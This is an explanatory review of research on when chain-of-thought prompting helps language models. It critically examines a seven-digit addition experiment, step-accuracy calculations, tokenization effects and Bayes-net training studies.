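# Does chain-of-thought prompting help only when the model has already learned each step?

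## Chain-of-thought prompting and the claim about learned steps

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a large language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers create one by pretraining a neural network, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts a very large body of text. During pretraining, the model also gains abilities such as translation and simple arithmetic. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task.

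Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that a large model can do many tasks without fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a prompt containing worked examples, called demonstrations (typically 10 to 100), followed by a new question. Adapting to a task from the prompt alone, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. GPT-3 could unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic this way. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from pretraining, and much of the later argument about chains depends on that question.

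In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written steps to the demonstrations. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11. The model then wrongly answers 27 to a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the demonstration also explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model works through the apples step by step, calculating 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. The written steps are the chain of thought, or chain for short. Giving the answer with no written steps is direct answering, which researchers use as the baseline for measuring a chain's effect.

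Eight demonstrations of this kind raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems. But the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion weights fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues noted that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains. Gains also varied by task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 with a chain and 56.1 without.

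### The claim and its two halves

One proposed explanation for this unevenness is that a chain of thought can only use what the model has already learned. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) concluded from an experiment on seven-digit addition that chain-of-thought prompting is "effective only when each reasoning step is well-learned in pretrained sub ...".

A sub-skill is a computation that forms one step of a larger task and can be tested in isolation. For example, subtracting 20 from 23 is a sub-skill of the apple problem. Step accuracy is how often the model gets a step right when it is tested alone. A decomposition is a way of splitting a task into steps, and most tasks have many. A correct chain is grounded if the model performs every step reliably, and ungrounded if it includes at least one step that the model has not learned to perform reliably. Whether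 a correct chain is grounded therefore depends on the model's training.

The claim is that chains of learned steps help (sufficiency) and, because of the word "only", that no other chains do (necessity). A single chain of learned steps that fails to beat direct answering would count against sufficiency, and a single chain with an unlearned step that beats it would count against necessity. An experiment can therefore support one part of the claim without testing the other. Tong and colleagues vary in how much they claim. They use the word "only" in an appendix. In the abstract, they call chains beneficial when the subtasks are easier to learn and the demonstrations for each are well chosen, and in the main text they add that performance "could be worse" with other decompositions.

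Intuitively, having learned each step could be enough for chain-of-thought prompting to help, because the chain composes the steps, using one step's output as the next one's input. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with products such as 4 × 23. A model that answers directly may have to learn the whole mapping from pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers to their products. A chain splits the problem into 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 10 = 80, 4 × 3 = 12 and 80 + 12 = 92, so a model that has learned one-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can reach the answer without having trained on a product of that type. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) also identifies composition as the difficulty, since pretraining may teach a model every step without indicating how the steps combine.

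How a problem is broken into steps also matters. In an example from *Large Language Models* (2026), a model prompted for 473 × 45 output a plan to use the standard multiplication method but got the product wrong. It gave the correct answer, 21,285, when the prompt listed the skills needed, such as extracting digits and multiplying single digits, and showed how to combine them in one multiplication. Both responses attempted a method, so the example compares two prompts more than it compares a chain of thought with a direct answer.

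### How reliable do the steps have to be?

"Well-learned" comes with no number attached, and a simple calculation shows why one is needed. Suppose a chain has K steps, the model gets each right with probability p, the steps succeed or fail independently, and a single error ruins the answer. The whole chain then succeeds with probability p^K. If direct answering succeeds with probability d, the chain helps when

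p^K > d, or equivalently p > d^(1/K).

Whether a chain of steps beats answering directly depends on the direct accuracy d and the number of steps K as much as on the step accuracy p, so a chain can help even when its steps are not well learned. Five steps at 80% accuracy give 0.80^5, or about 0.33. Few people would call a step well learned if the model gets it wrong one time in five, yet 0.33 is more than three times a direct accuracy of 0.10. Against that baseline, any step accuracy above about 63% is enough for a five-step chain to help. A chain of well-learned steps can also make the model slightly worse. Five steps at 99% give 0.99^5, or about 0.95, which is below a direct accuracy of 0.97.

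Longer chains also require each step to be more accurate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula in terms of the error rate per step, ε, and bounds the chance of success over N steps, (1 − ε)^N, by e^(−εN). An error rate of 1% leaves a 95% chance of success over five steps but only 37% over a hundred. When steps differ in difficulty, the product of their separate accuracies replaces p^K, and one weak step can cause most of the failures. For example, four steps at 99% and one at 50% give a 48% chance of success. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) likewise identifies a single poorly supported subtask as a possible bottleneck.

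Wei and colleagues tested 14 models on word problems that need one operation and on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several. Their results allow a rough check on real problems. Direct accuracy on the one-step problems can stand in for p. If each MultiArith problem takes two steps, the expected accuracy of a chain is p². The table shows accuracies for eight of the models, in percent.

| Model | One-step problems, direct (p) | Expected with a chain (p²) | MultiArith, direct (d) | MultiArith, with a chain |
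|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 88.5 | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9 | 82.6 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9 | 77.3 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2 | 53.6 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| PaLM 8B | 41.8 | 17.5 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| LaMDA 68B | 36.5 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 13.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| LaMDA 8B | 8.0 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

Although the formula is crude, it is right for all 14 models. Chain-of-thought prompting helps where p² exceeds d and hurts where it does not. With three steps per problem, the rule is right for 12 of the 14. The harm to small models then needs no special explanation, since two unreliable steps in a row are less likely to be right than one guess.

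PaLM 8B and LaMDA 68B are hard to reconcile with the claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps only when the model has already learned each step. Both failed more than half of the one-step problems, yet chain-of-thought prompting nearly quadrupled their accuracy on MultiArith. If "well-learned" means reliable, it helped these models with steps they had not learned well. However, one-step accuracy is an imperfect estimate of p, because a one-step word problem tests reading as well as arithmetic. A model may handle "3 + 6" inside a chain much better than it handles a word problem. LaMDA 68B would need a step accuracy of about 57% to reach 32.4% on two-step problems, well above the 36.5% one-step accuracy in the table.

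The assumptions behind p^K also fail in known ways. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words came in. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. When the researchers planted wrong sums in earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Accuracy on an isolated step can therefore overstate accuracy on the same step late in a long chain, which weakens the claim that learning each step is sufficient for long tasks. However, a model that notices and corrects its errors can do better than p^K.

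d also depends on the steps. In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) treat a task as a series of random moves from one state to the next and assume that the model infers the moves by counting what happens in its demonstrations. Noise in the steps accumulates over the whole path. A model that answers directly has to find the right answer despite all of that noise, while a model that uses a chain deals with it one step at a time. In their analysis, noisier steps therefore tend to increase the chain's relative advantage. They also find that chains save the most demonstrations when every step follows the same rule, because each demonstration then contains several examples of that rule. The benefit in their analysis depends on the structure of the task, and prior mastery of the steps is not a factor.

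### Rival explanations

Chain-of-thought prompting might help for reasons that have little to do with learned steps. One possible reason is that writing out steps gives the model more serial computation. A language model passes text through a fixed number of layers, and written steps extend its computation beyond that depth, as *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Another possible reason is that the demonstrations show a familiar format. In several studies that Pan and colleagues review, the relevance and order of the demonstrations mattered more than the validity of the reasoning in them. A model might also learn a new procedure from the prompt itself. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) explores this possibility with a prompt that spells out an algorithm for addition.

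These explanations all bear on whether the model must have learned each step, because each describes a way that chain-of-thought prompting could help even if it hadn't. They are compatible with one another and with the claim that having learned each step is sufficient for the prompting to help. Distinguishing them requires experiments that vary one factor at a time, for instance by replacing the steps with meaningless filler.

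### Three places a chain can come from

Chain-of-thought experiments also differ in who writes the steps and which question the steps are for, so results from one setup may not hold in another.

In Wei and colleagues' method, the prompt includes a demonstration of a chain of thought for a different question. The model has to infer how to break the new problem into steps, then carry out every step itself on the new numbers. Tong and colleagues tested addition this way, with up to five demonstrations in the prompt.

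A model can also write a chain of thought without a demonstration. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, reports that adding "Think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. Wei and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-3 with demonstrations and measured 33.8% for direct answering and 91.7% with a chain. The prompts came from different research groups, but the comparison suggests that most of the benefit was available without showing the model a chain. Without a demonstration, the model also chooses how to break the problem down, presumably in a way that resembles its training text. Its success is therefore consistent with the claim about learned steps but is a weak test of it, because the model rarely has to attempt an unfamiliar chain.

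Finally, an experimenter can give the model correct steps for the very question it has to answer, which makes the task much easier. A model with 80% step accuracy that receives the first four of five steps has only one left to perform, so it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 33% if it had to perform all five. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, and accuracy at turn 100 was much higher than when the earlier answers contained errors. A gain under these conditions is evidence that the model can use good intermediate results, but not that it could have produced them.

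Training complicates all three arrangements. Sprague and colleagues point out that developers now train models after pretraining to write out steps by default on reasoning problems, as ChatGPT does. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) notes that on mathematical problems, this makes models set subgoals and check intermediate results more often. It can also change how errors spread. In the running-sum task, the Qwen3 versions trained to reason at length kept a steady accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Asking such a model for steps may change very little, and an experimenter who wants a direct answer has to suppress the chain. What the model has "already learned" includes the steps this later training taught it and the habit of joining them together.

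## The seven-digit addition experiment

Tong and colleagues wanted a language model to add seven-digit numbers by breaking the problem into easier sums. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion weights that Meta released for public download. They wrote two chains of thought that split the problem differently but reach the same correct answer. They trained the model on the steps of one chain and compared both chains with direct answering.

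### How they trained the model

According to Tong and colleagues, the pretrained model could already do simple multiplication and add numbers of up to five digits reliably. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 six-digit additions so that it would learn that step too. Then they fine-tuned it again on the steps of the grounded chain.

Both times they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

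W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the correction. Training changes only B and A. *Goat* (2023), an earlier project, fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights for arithmetic, with r and α both set to 64. At that rank, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 adjustable numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in the matrix.

Tong and colleagues report using 500,000 samples built with the grounded decomposition for the second round of training in the main text, but 10,000 examples for each step in the appendix, which makes 50,000 for a chain of five steps. An extra zero typed by mistake might explain the difference in size, but the two descriptions also suggest different kinds of training. Separate examples of each step would teach the model the steps but not how to join them. Samples containing the whole chain would also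 teach it the order of the steps and how to combine their results, so a good score afterwards would be weaker evidence of what prompting can do by itself.

### One sum, two chains

The example in their appendix is 1234561 + 1323212, which equals 2557773. The grounded chain splits off the last digit of each number, while the ungrounded chain splits off the first digit, which stands for a million. The table shows both chains, including the results that the appendix leaves out.

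| | Grounded chain | Ungrounded chain |
|---|---|---|
| Split the first number | 1234561 = 1234560 + 1 | 1234561 = 1000000 + 234561 |
| Split the second number | 1323212 = 1323210 + 2 | 1323212 = 1000000 + 323212 |
| Do the hard sum | (123456 + 132321) × 10 = 2557770 | 234561 + 323212 = 557773 |
| Do the easy sum | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1000000 + 1000000 = 2000000 |
| Combine | 2557770 + 3 = 2557773 | 2000000 + 557773 = 2557773 |

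The grounded chain turns a seven-digit sum into a six-digit one by dropping the final zero from each number. Both 1234560 and 1323210 end in zero, so the model can add 123456 and 132321 and multiply the result by ten.

No column in this example adds up to more than 9, so there is nothing to carry. With other numbers, carrying can make the last step of either chain harder. If the last digits are 7 and 8, the grounded chain ends by adding 15 to a number that ends in zero, which changes the tens digit and sometimes digits further left. A carry from the last digits occurs in 45% of random pairs. If the two six-digit remainders in the ungrounded chain add up to a million or more, as they do about half the time, the last step must also add a million. The two chains look about equally hard on paper, since each has one six-digit sum, one trivial sum, and a last step that combines two parts into a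 number of seven digits or more.

### What they found

Tong and colleagues tested the model with zero to five demonstrations in the prompt. The grounded chain raised accuracy substantially above direct answering. The ungrounded chain did worse than direct answering, and its accuracy fell further as they added demonstrations. They plot the accuracies as curves but don't give the numbers in the text. In the appendix, they state the second result more mildly, writing that the ungrounded chain gives no benefit and can reduce accuracy.

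This result is the basis for their claim that only chains of learned steps help. They describe a chain as a series of in-context updates "rather than an arbitrary logical derivation", and they say the experiment supports a theorem that bounds a chain's error by the errors of its steps.

If the result holds up, it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any correct chain helps by giving the model more room to compute. The ungrounded chain was correct and gave the model extra text to work with, but accuracy still fell. The result is weaker evidence about why one chain worked and the other failed.

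### Their other tests with addition

Tong and colleagues ran three more tests involving addition, one of which measured how far skill at six-digit addition extends to longer numbers. They compared three versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 350 new problems with six to ten digits. They fine-tuned the strong version on 20,000 separate six-digit additions and the medium version on the same additions joined into one long text. The weak version was the original model. At six digits, the strong version was the most accurate and the weak version the least, but the gap narrowed as the numbers grew, and all three ended up with similarly low accuracy.

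This suggests that a model can learn six-digit addition without learning to add longer numbers, which supports the premise of the main experiment, but it does not test chains. The medium version is also hard to interpret because Tong and colleagues say they generally cut training texts off at 512 tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads as units. If they did so here, the medium version was trained on at most a few dozen of the 20,000 additions.

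Tong and colleagues also trained the model on addition with the grounded chain while Shakespeare made up 0%, 20% or 50% of the training text, then tested it on new addition problems. Accuracy fell slightly as the share of Shakespeare rose. They concluded that models can learn to ignore irrelevant steps in a chain, which their theorem requires. But the passages surrounded the arithmetic and were not steps in it, and a model that learns to skip verse may still be misled by a useless calculation. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the main result, because a model that could ignore unhelpful steps should have done about as well with the ungrounded chain as with direct answering, and it did worse.

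In the last test, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, between 1 and 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition with the plus signs changed. In one version, every plus sign became a multiplication sign, but the answers were still sums. With few demonstrations, the model leaned towards multiplying, and its output depended strongly on the sign. With more demonstrations, it depended less on the sign and became more confident in the correct digits. In another version, the signs varied at random among multiplication, division and subtraction. There, more demonstrations made the model depend more on the sign, and its confidence stayed low. Consistent demonstrations can thus lead a model to use a skill it already has, even when the problem is mislabelled. In the chain experiment, consistent demonstrations of a correct method lowered accuracy, so something about that method must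 have been hard for the model to carry out.

### Had the model learned the ungrounded steps?

The experiment supports its conclusion only if the ungrounded chain contains at least one step that the model could not do reliably. In the main text, Tong and colleagues say that the chain's steps still require seven-digit addition. But the hard sum in the chain they print is 234561 + 323212. Both numbers have six digits, and the model had just trained on 20,000 sums of that length.

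The rule for splitting the numbers might explain the mismatch. Both numbers in the printed example begin with 1, so the example fits two different rules. One is to split off the first digit, whatever it is, which always leaves at most six digits. The other is to split off exactly one million, which turns 4234561 + 3323212 into 2000000 plus 3234561 + 2323212 and leaves seven-digit numbers to add. Both numbers begin with 1 in only about 1 in 81 random pairs of seven-digit numbers, so under the second rule nearly every problem would still contain a seven-digit number. The main text would then be right and the printed example unusual. Tong and colleagues do not say which rule they used.

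The paper says that the steps in the ungrounded chain do not match "well-supported arithmetic routines" from pretraining, but it does not report the model's accuracy on each step. Without those accuracies, we can't tell whether the result counts for or against the claim. If the model was bad at one of the steps, the chain should fail if the claim is true. If the model was good at all of them, the chain was in fact grounded, and its failure counts against the idea that knowing each step is enough for chain-of-thought prompting to help.

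Suppose the model splits off the first digit, gets the six-digit sum right 95% of the time and gets each of the other four steps right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the ungrounded chain succeeds about 91% of the time (0.95 × 0.99⁴). Direct answering would have to exceed 91% accuracy to beat it, which would leave the grounded chain little room for a substantial gain. So either the model often failed at some step of the ungrounded chain, or it could do the steps alone but not in sequence, or it did not follow the chain as shown. Tong and colleagues give the first explanation. Testing each step separately on a few hundred questions would have shown whether it is right.

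### Skill or practice?

Tong and colleagues trained the model on the steps of the grounded chain but not on those of the ungrounded chain. They kept the LoRA settings fixed and argued that this isolates the effect of skill at each step from other factors. But fixed settings cannot separate skill from familiarity with the format when the model is trained on only one chain. Before the test, the model had seen at least 50,000 examples in the style of the grounded chain and none in the style of the other. It may have done well on the grounded chain because it could do the steps, or because it had been trained on that wording, layout and order of calculation.

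The comparison also depends on which model was given which prompt. From the main text, it seems that one model, trained on the grounded steps, received both chains. If so, the training may have caused some of the harm, since a model trained to split numbers one way may start doing so even when the prompt shows another way, and mix the two. In the appendix, Tong and colleagues write that they did no additional fine-tuning for the ungrounded chain, which could mean that they tested it on the model from before the second round. The two chains would then have run on different models, and the gap between their results would reflect both the prompt and the extra training. Similarly, if the direct-answer baseline came from the less trained model, some of the grounded chain's gain may be due to training that would have improved direct answers too.

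With zero demonstrations, a model that has practised the grounded chain can still produce it, but without similar practice it would not produce the ungrounded chain unless the instructions described the method. The curve for the ungrounded chain may therefore begin with a model that is not using that chain, and fall as demonstrations are added and the model starts using it.

### How the model reads numbers

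The two chains also differ in how well they fit the way Llama models tokenize numbers. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, starting from the left. Llama 3.2 uses the same scheme, so it splits 1234561 into 123, 456 and 1, and 1323212 into 132, 321 and 2.

The grounded chain splits each number at a token boundary. Splitting off the last digit removes the last token and leaves the tokens 123 and 456 unchanged. The hard sum gives 255777, which the model writes as the tokens 255 and 777, and the easy sum gives 3. The final answer consists of the tokens 255, 777 and 3, so in this example the model can finish by copying its earlier results one after the other.

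The ungrounded chain splits numbers at points that don't match the token boundaries. Removing the first digit turns the tokens 123, 456 and 1 into 234 and 561, so none of the original tokens remain. The hard sum produces 557 and 773, which the model has to combine with 2000000 to get 255, 777 and 3. This moves every digit to a different position within its token. Splitting 1234561 into 1000000 and 234561 is trivial for a person but may be the hardest step in the chain for this model.

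These groupings can affect accuracy greatly even when the arithmetic stays the same. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. Both models also grouped digits in threes from the left, but adding commas, as in 8,302,080, made them group the digits from the right. With eight demonstrations, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also did better on ten-digit addition and subtraction when digits were grouped from the right.

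Singh and Strouse ran controls that the chain experiment lacks. Commas might help because they are common in training text, so the researchers also tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, which worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, which might give the model more computation. To test this, Singh and Strouse placed the separators by counting from the left instead of the right. This added just as many tokens but did not help, which left grouping as the remaining explanation. Accuracy fell most when the answer had more digits than either number being added, because the groups in the answer then no longer lined up with those in the question. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of those problems right, and its wrong answers nearly always had an error in the fourth digit. About 60% of random pairs of seven-digit numbers have an eight-digit sum, but the pair in the example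 that Tong and colleagues print does not.

One of these tests closely resembles a chain of thought. Singh and Strouse used demonstrations to get GPT-3.5 to rewrite each problem with commas before answering it, and accuracy rose nearly to the level it reached when the problems already had commas. Answering with commas, without first rewriting the problem, helped much less. The rewriting step involved no arithmetic, but it put the numbers into a form the model could add more easily. The same effect may partly explain why the grounded chain succeeded.

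They also found a possible reason for the decline with more demonstrations. When they gave GPT-3.5 problems grouped from the right but showed it answers grouped from the left, it used the demonstrated format 13.3% of the time after one demonstration and 98.9% after eight. Its accuracy fell as it used that format more often. The ungrounded chain may have done worse with each demonstration because the model similarly replaced a method that worked with one that did not. That would explain the decline, but not whether the new method failed because of unlearned steps, an unpractised layout or awkward tokens.

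This could still be consistent with the claim about learned steps. If Llama cannot reliably split a million off a seven-digit number, that split is an unlearned step and the chain is ungrounded. But the reason would differ from the one Tong and colleagues give, and it would not apply to a model that reads digits one at a time.

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch to add four numbers below 1,000. Some models wrote the answer normally, and others wrote it backwards, with the units first, as people do when they add on paper. The models learned the normal format faster overall, even though the backwards format should be easier because each carry is available when the model needs it. In both formats, they learned the leading digits before the units. When Zhao and colleagues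 replaced the leading digit in the backwards training answers with a random one, the models failed to learn the other digits too. These models evidently didn't build on the steps that make addition easy for a person. A chain of thought that looks grounded to its author may therefore not be, which is another reason to measure the steps directly.

### The experiment that would separate the explanations

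A crossed design would train a separate copy of the model on each chain and leave another copy with only the six-digit training. It would then test every copy with both chains and with direct answering. Training on a chain's steps can make that chain grounded, so the labels "grounded" and "ungrounded" are no longer useful here. The table labels the two chains last-digit and first-digit, and shows what each explanation predicts.

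| Extra training | If learned steps matter | If practice with the format matters | If fit with the tokens matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each chain helps if the model passes a separate test of its steps | Neither chain helps | The last-digit chain does better |
| Last-digit chain | The last-digit chain helps, and the other helps if the model passes a test of its steps | Only the last-digit chain helps | The last-digit chain does better |
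| First-digit chain | The first-digit chain helps, and the other helps if the model passes a test of its steps | Only the first-digit chain helps | The last-digit chain still does better |

Tong and colleagues' results come from the middle row if they used one model. If they used two, the results for one chain come from the middle row and those for the other come from the top row. All three explanations fit the results if the model was bad at some step of the first-digit chain. The bottom row would test the token explanation. If training on the first-digit chain made it work as well as the last-digit chain, the fit with the tokens could not be the main cause.

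The bottom row, however, would not separate the effect of knowing the steps from that of practice with the format, because training on a chain teaches both. To separate them, a researcher could train the model on the first-digit steps as bare equations, shuffled among unrelated problems, and show it the full chain only in the prompt. The chain should then help if learned steps are what matter, but not if practice with the format is. A reverse test would teach the chain's format on three-digit numbers and leave the longer steps untaught, and the predictions would swap. Comparing the top and middle rows would also reveal any interference between the chains, because the first-digit chain would then do worse after training on its rival than after no extra training.

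Practice with a step-by-step format is not always enough, at least in another kind of model, because the format can be harder to learn than the task it breaks down. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes experiments on five-digit addition with Mamba, a model that compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. Versions trained to write only the answer, forwards or backwards, reached perfect accuracy on five-digit sums but had little success with longer ones. Another version was trained to write a long chain of memory commands with the result of each. It did poorly even on five-digit sums, despite extensive tuning and training examples that all used this format.

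*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) is the closest existing study to a crossed design. Dalton tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of training on two-, four- and six-digit additions. The first version had learned from example responses, the second also from preferences between responses, and the third also from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Only the third version gained significantly from writing a chain of thought, by 6.2 percentage points, and its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. The third version sometimes never stopped writing, and the comparison covers only problems on which a version finished its response both with and without a chain, between 291 and 383 for each version.

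Dalton then swapped the chains. Each version received chains that the others had written for the same problem and had only to give the final answer. Given the same chains, all three versions did about equally well, and all three did best with chains from the third version. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to write chains more than its ability to use them. This is consistent with the claim about learned steps, under which later training should help the model produce the steps. But the swapped chains already contained the intermediate results, so the model receiving them had little addition left to do, and Dalton did not compare different decompositions.

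Dalton also looked for the carries inside the models. Simple classifiers could read them from the internal activity of the first and third versions about equally well, even though the third wrote more useful chains. But when Dalton replaced the relevant activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry, the answer never changed as the new carry required in any of 64 attempts. A model can contain information about a carry without using it to add, so the classifier results don't show that the first version had learned the step and lacked only the ability to write it down usefully.

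With one change, the swapping method could test Tong and colleagues' two chains. A model trained on the last-digit chain would receive the first-digit chain for the problem it has to solve, once with every intermediate result filled in and once with the results blank. If the model fails even with the results, it has trouble with the format. If it succeeds with them and fails without them, it can follow the chain but cannot do the steps.

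## Small models trained on fragments of a probability network

The addition experiment started from a pretrained model, so it is hard to tell exactly which steps the model already knew. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) avoided this problem in *Why think step-by-step?* by training small models from scratch on text they generated. They controlled which facts a model ever saw together, then tested when intermediate steps improved its answers.

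Their hypothesis concerns the way training text is organised. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. Articles about France name Paris as the capital, and articles about Paris describe its weather, but few texts go straight from the country to the climate of its capital. A model trained on such articles could still get there in two steps. Call the country A, its capital B and the capital's climate C. Then

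P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A).

The formula multiplies the chance that a city B is the capital by the chance that B has the climate in question, then adds these products over all possible capitals. It holds if, once the capital is known, knowing the country adds no information about the climate. For France, only the term for Paris is nonzero because Paris is certainly the capital, but when the links are uncertain, the other terms also contribute to the sum.

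A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a diagram of links like these. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. In the example, arrows run from country to capital and from capital to climate, but not from country to climate.

### How the experiment worked

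Prystawski and colleagues generated 100 random networks, each with 100 variables joined by 100 arrows. Each variable had the value 0 or 1. They drew most of the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that a variable could noticeably influence another several arrows away. In each network, they picked 25 held-out pairs of variables that had a strong influence on each other but no arrow between them. These pairs correspond to France and its capital's climate. They kept the 10 networks whose held-out pairs were most closely related, because with weakly related pairs a model could have scored well by outputting how often one variable is 1, without using the value of the other.

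They then generated a million training samples for each network. Each sample has a first line naming the variable that will come last, followed by a list of variables with their values (such as X42=1) in random order. In the main condition, each sample covered one neighbourhood of the network, which was a randomly chosen variable and everything within a few arrows of it. The researchers dropped each of these variables with 20% probability, and if both members of a held-out pair remained, they removed one.

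Two other conditions changed which variables appeared together in the samples. In one, the neighbourhoods came from a different network with the same variable names, so variables that appeared together were usually only weakly related. In the other, called fully observed, each sample covered the whole network.

The researchers trained a separate transformer on each network's samples. It had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but only about 33 million weights. They then gave it the value of one variable in a held-out pair and measured the probability it assigned to the other, using four methods:

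- In direct answering, the model predicts the target immediately.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers choose the intermediate variables and the model fills in their values before it predicts the target. They choose the smallest set that d-separates the pair, which means that once the values in the set are known, the first variable says nothing more about the target. Slides by Prystawski and colleagues note that one or two variables were generally enough.
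- In free generation, the model chooses the intermediate variables as well as their values, and continues until it writes the target's name.
- As a control, the model fills in the same number of variables as in the scaffold, but the researchers pick them at random from the rest of the network.

For the three methods with steps, they ran the model ten times and averaged the probabilities.

### When the steps helped

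The table shows mean squared errors on the held-out pairs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These figures come from the first version of the paper, by Prystawski and Goodman. The final version reports a new run of the experiment and plots the corresponding errors.

| Training samples | Direct answering | Scaffolded | Free | Irrelevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct neighbourhoods | .036 [.029, .044] | .012 [.009, .015] | .011 [.010, .013] | .035 [.028, .043] |
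| Wrong neighbourhoods | .104 [.097, .111] | .097 [.090, .104] | .097 [.090, .104] | .104 [.096, .112] |
| Fully observed | .002 [.001, .003] | .001 [.001, .002] | .010 [.009, .012] | .002 [.001, .004] |

For models trained on correct neighbourhoods, relevant steps cut the error by about two-thirds, from .036 (a typical miss of 19 percentage points) to .011 (about 10 points). The models did as well when they chose their own steps (free generation) as when the researchers chose them. Results were similar when neighbourhood sizes were drawn from a different distribution, with errors of .042 for direct answering and .014 for free generation.

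Irrelevant steps made no difference, even though they gave the model as much extra text and computation as the scaffold did. The benefit in this task must therefore come from what the steps contain. This counts against the idea that chains help mainly by allowing more computation, but the test is weak because the problem needs only one or two intermediate variables.

No method worked with the wrong neighbourhoods. The scaffold was still a logically correct route from one variable to the other, but it was an ungrounded chain because the models had not learned the links along it. Its error was hardly lower than with direct answering, and the intervals overlap. This supports the claim that a chain with unlearned steps doesn't help. It also did no harm, unlike the ungrounded chain in the addition experiment, but direct answering was already so poor that there was little room to do worse. The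 models mostly gave the target's overall frequency, ignoring the variable they were given.

A chain of thought can fail to help even when a model has learned each step. In the first version of the experiment, the fully observed models were trained on samples that included every variable, so they saw the "held-out" pairs together and learned to predict one variable from the other directly. Free generation raised their error from .002 to .010. These models wrote very long chains, and each unnecessary variable could add noise to a prediction that was already almost perfect. Models trained on correct neighbourhoods also needed no steps for pairs they had seen together. For closely related pairs that the researchers had not held out, direct answering had an error of only .007 [.005, .008].

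In the final version, the researchers also removed one member of each held-out pair from the fully observed samples, so the models saw the steps but never the direct link. Even so, free generation performed almost identically to direct answering, and both improved slowly. A likely reason is that these samples contained at least 75 variables each, so the models rarely practised predicting a variable from just one other. These models also learned the pairs they did see together less well than the models trained on neighbourhoods did, so seeing a step in training was evidently not enough to learn it well.

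### Which steps the models chose

Prystawski and colleagues also checked whether the self-written chains contained the right variables. In the final version, 71% of the chains d-separated the pair when the neighbourhoods were correct, compared with 34% when they were wrong. The fully observed models reached 69%, probably because a chain that lists enough variables will include the right ones by accident. The neighbourhood models wrote shorter chains, so their 71% is better evidence that they had learned which variables were relevant. The other 29% reduced accuracy little, since free generation was about as accurate overall as scaffolded generation.

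Learning the links and chaining them also took less training than learning the distant relationships directly. A model trained on complete samples, with nothing held out, needed about 650 million tokens before its direct answers were as accurate as those from free generation after about 200 million tokens of neighbourhood samples. With still more training, direct answering could overtake the chain, so the advantage of a chain depends partly on how long the model has trained.

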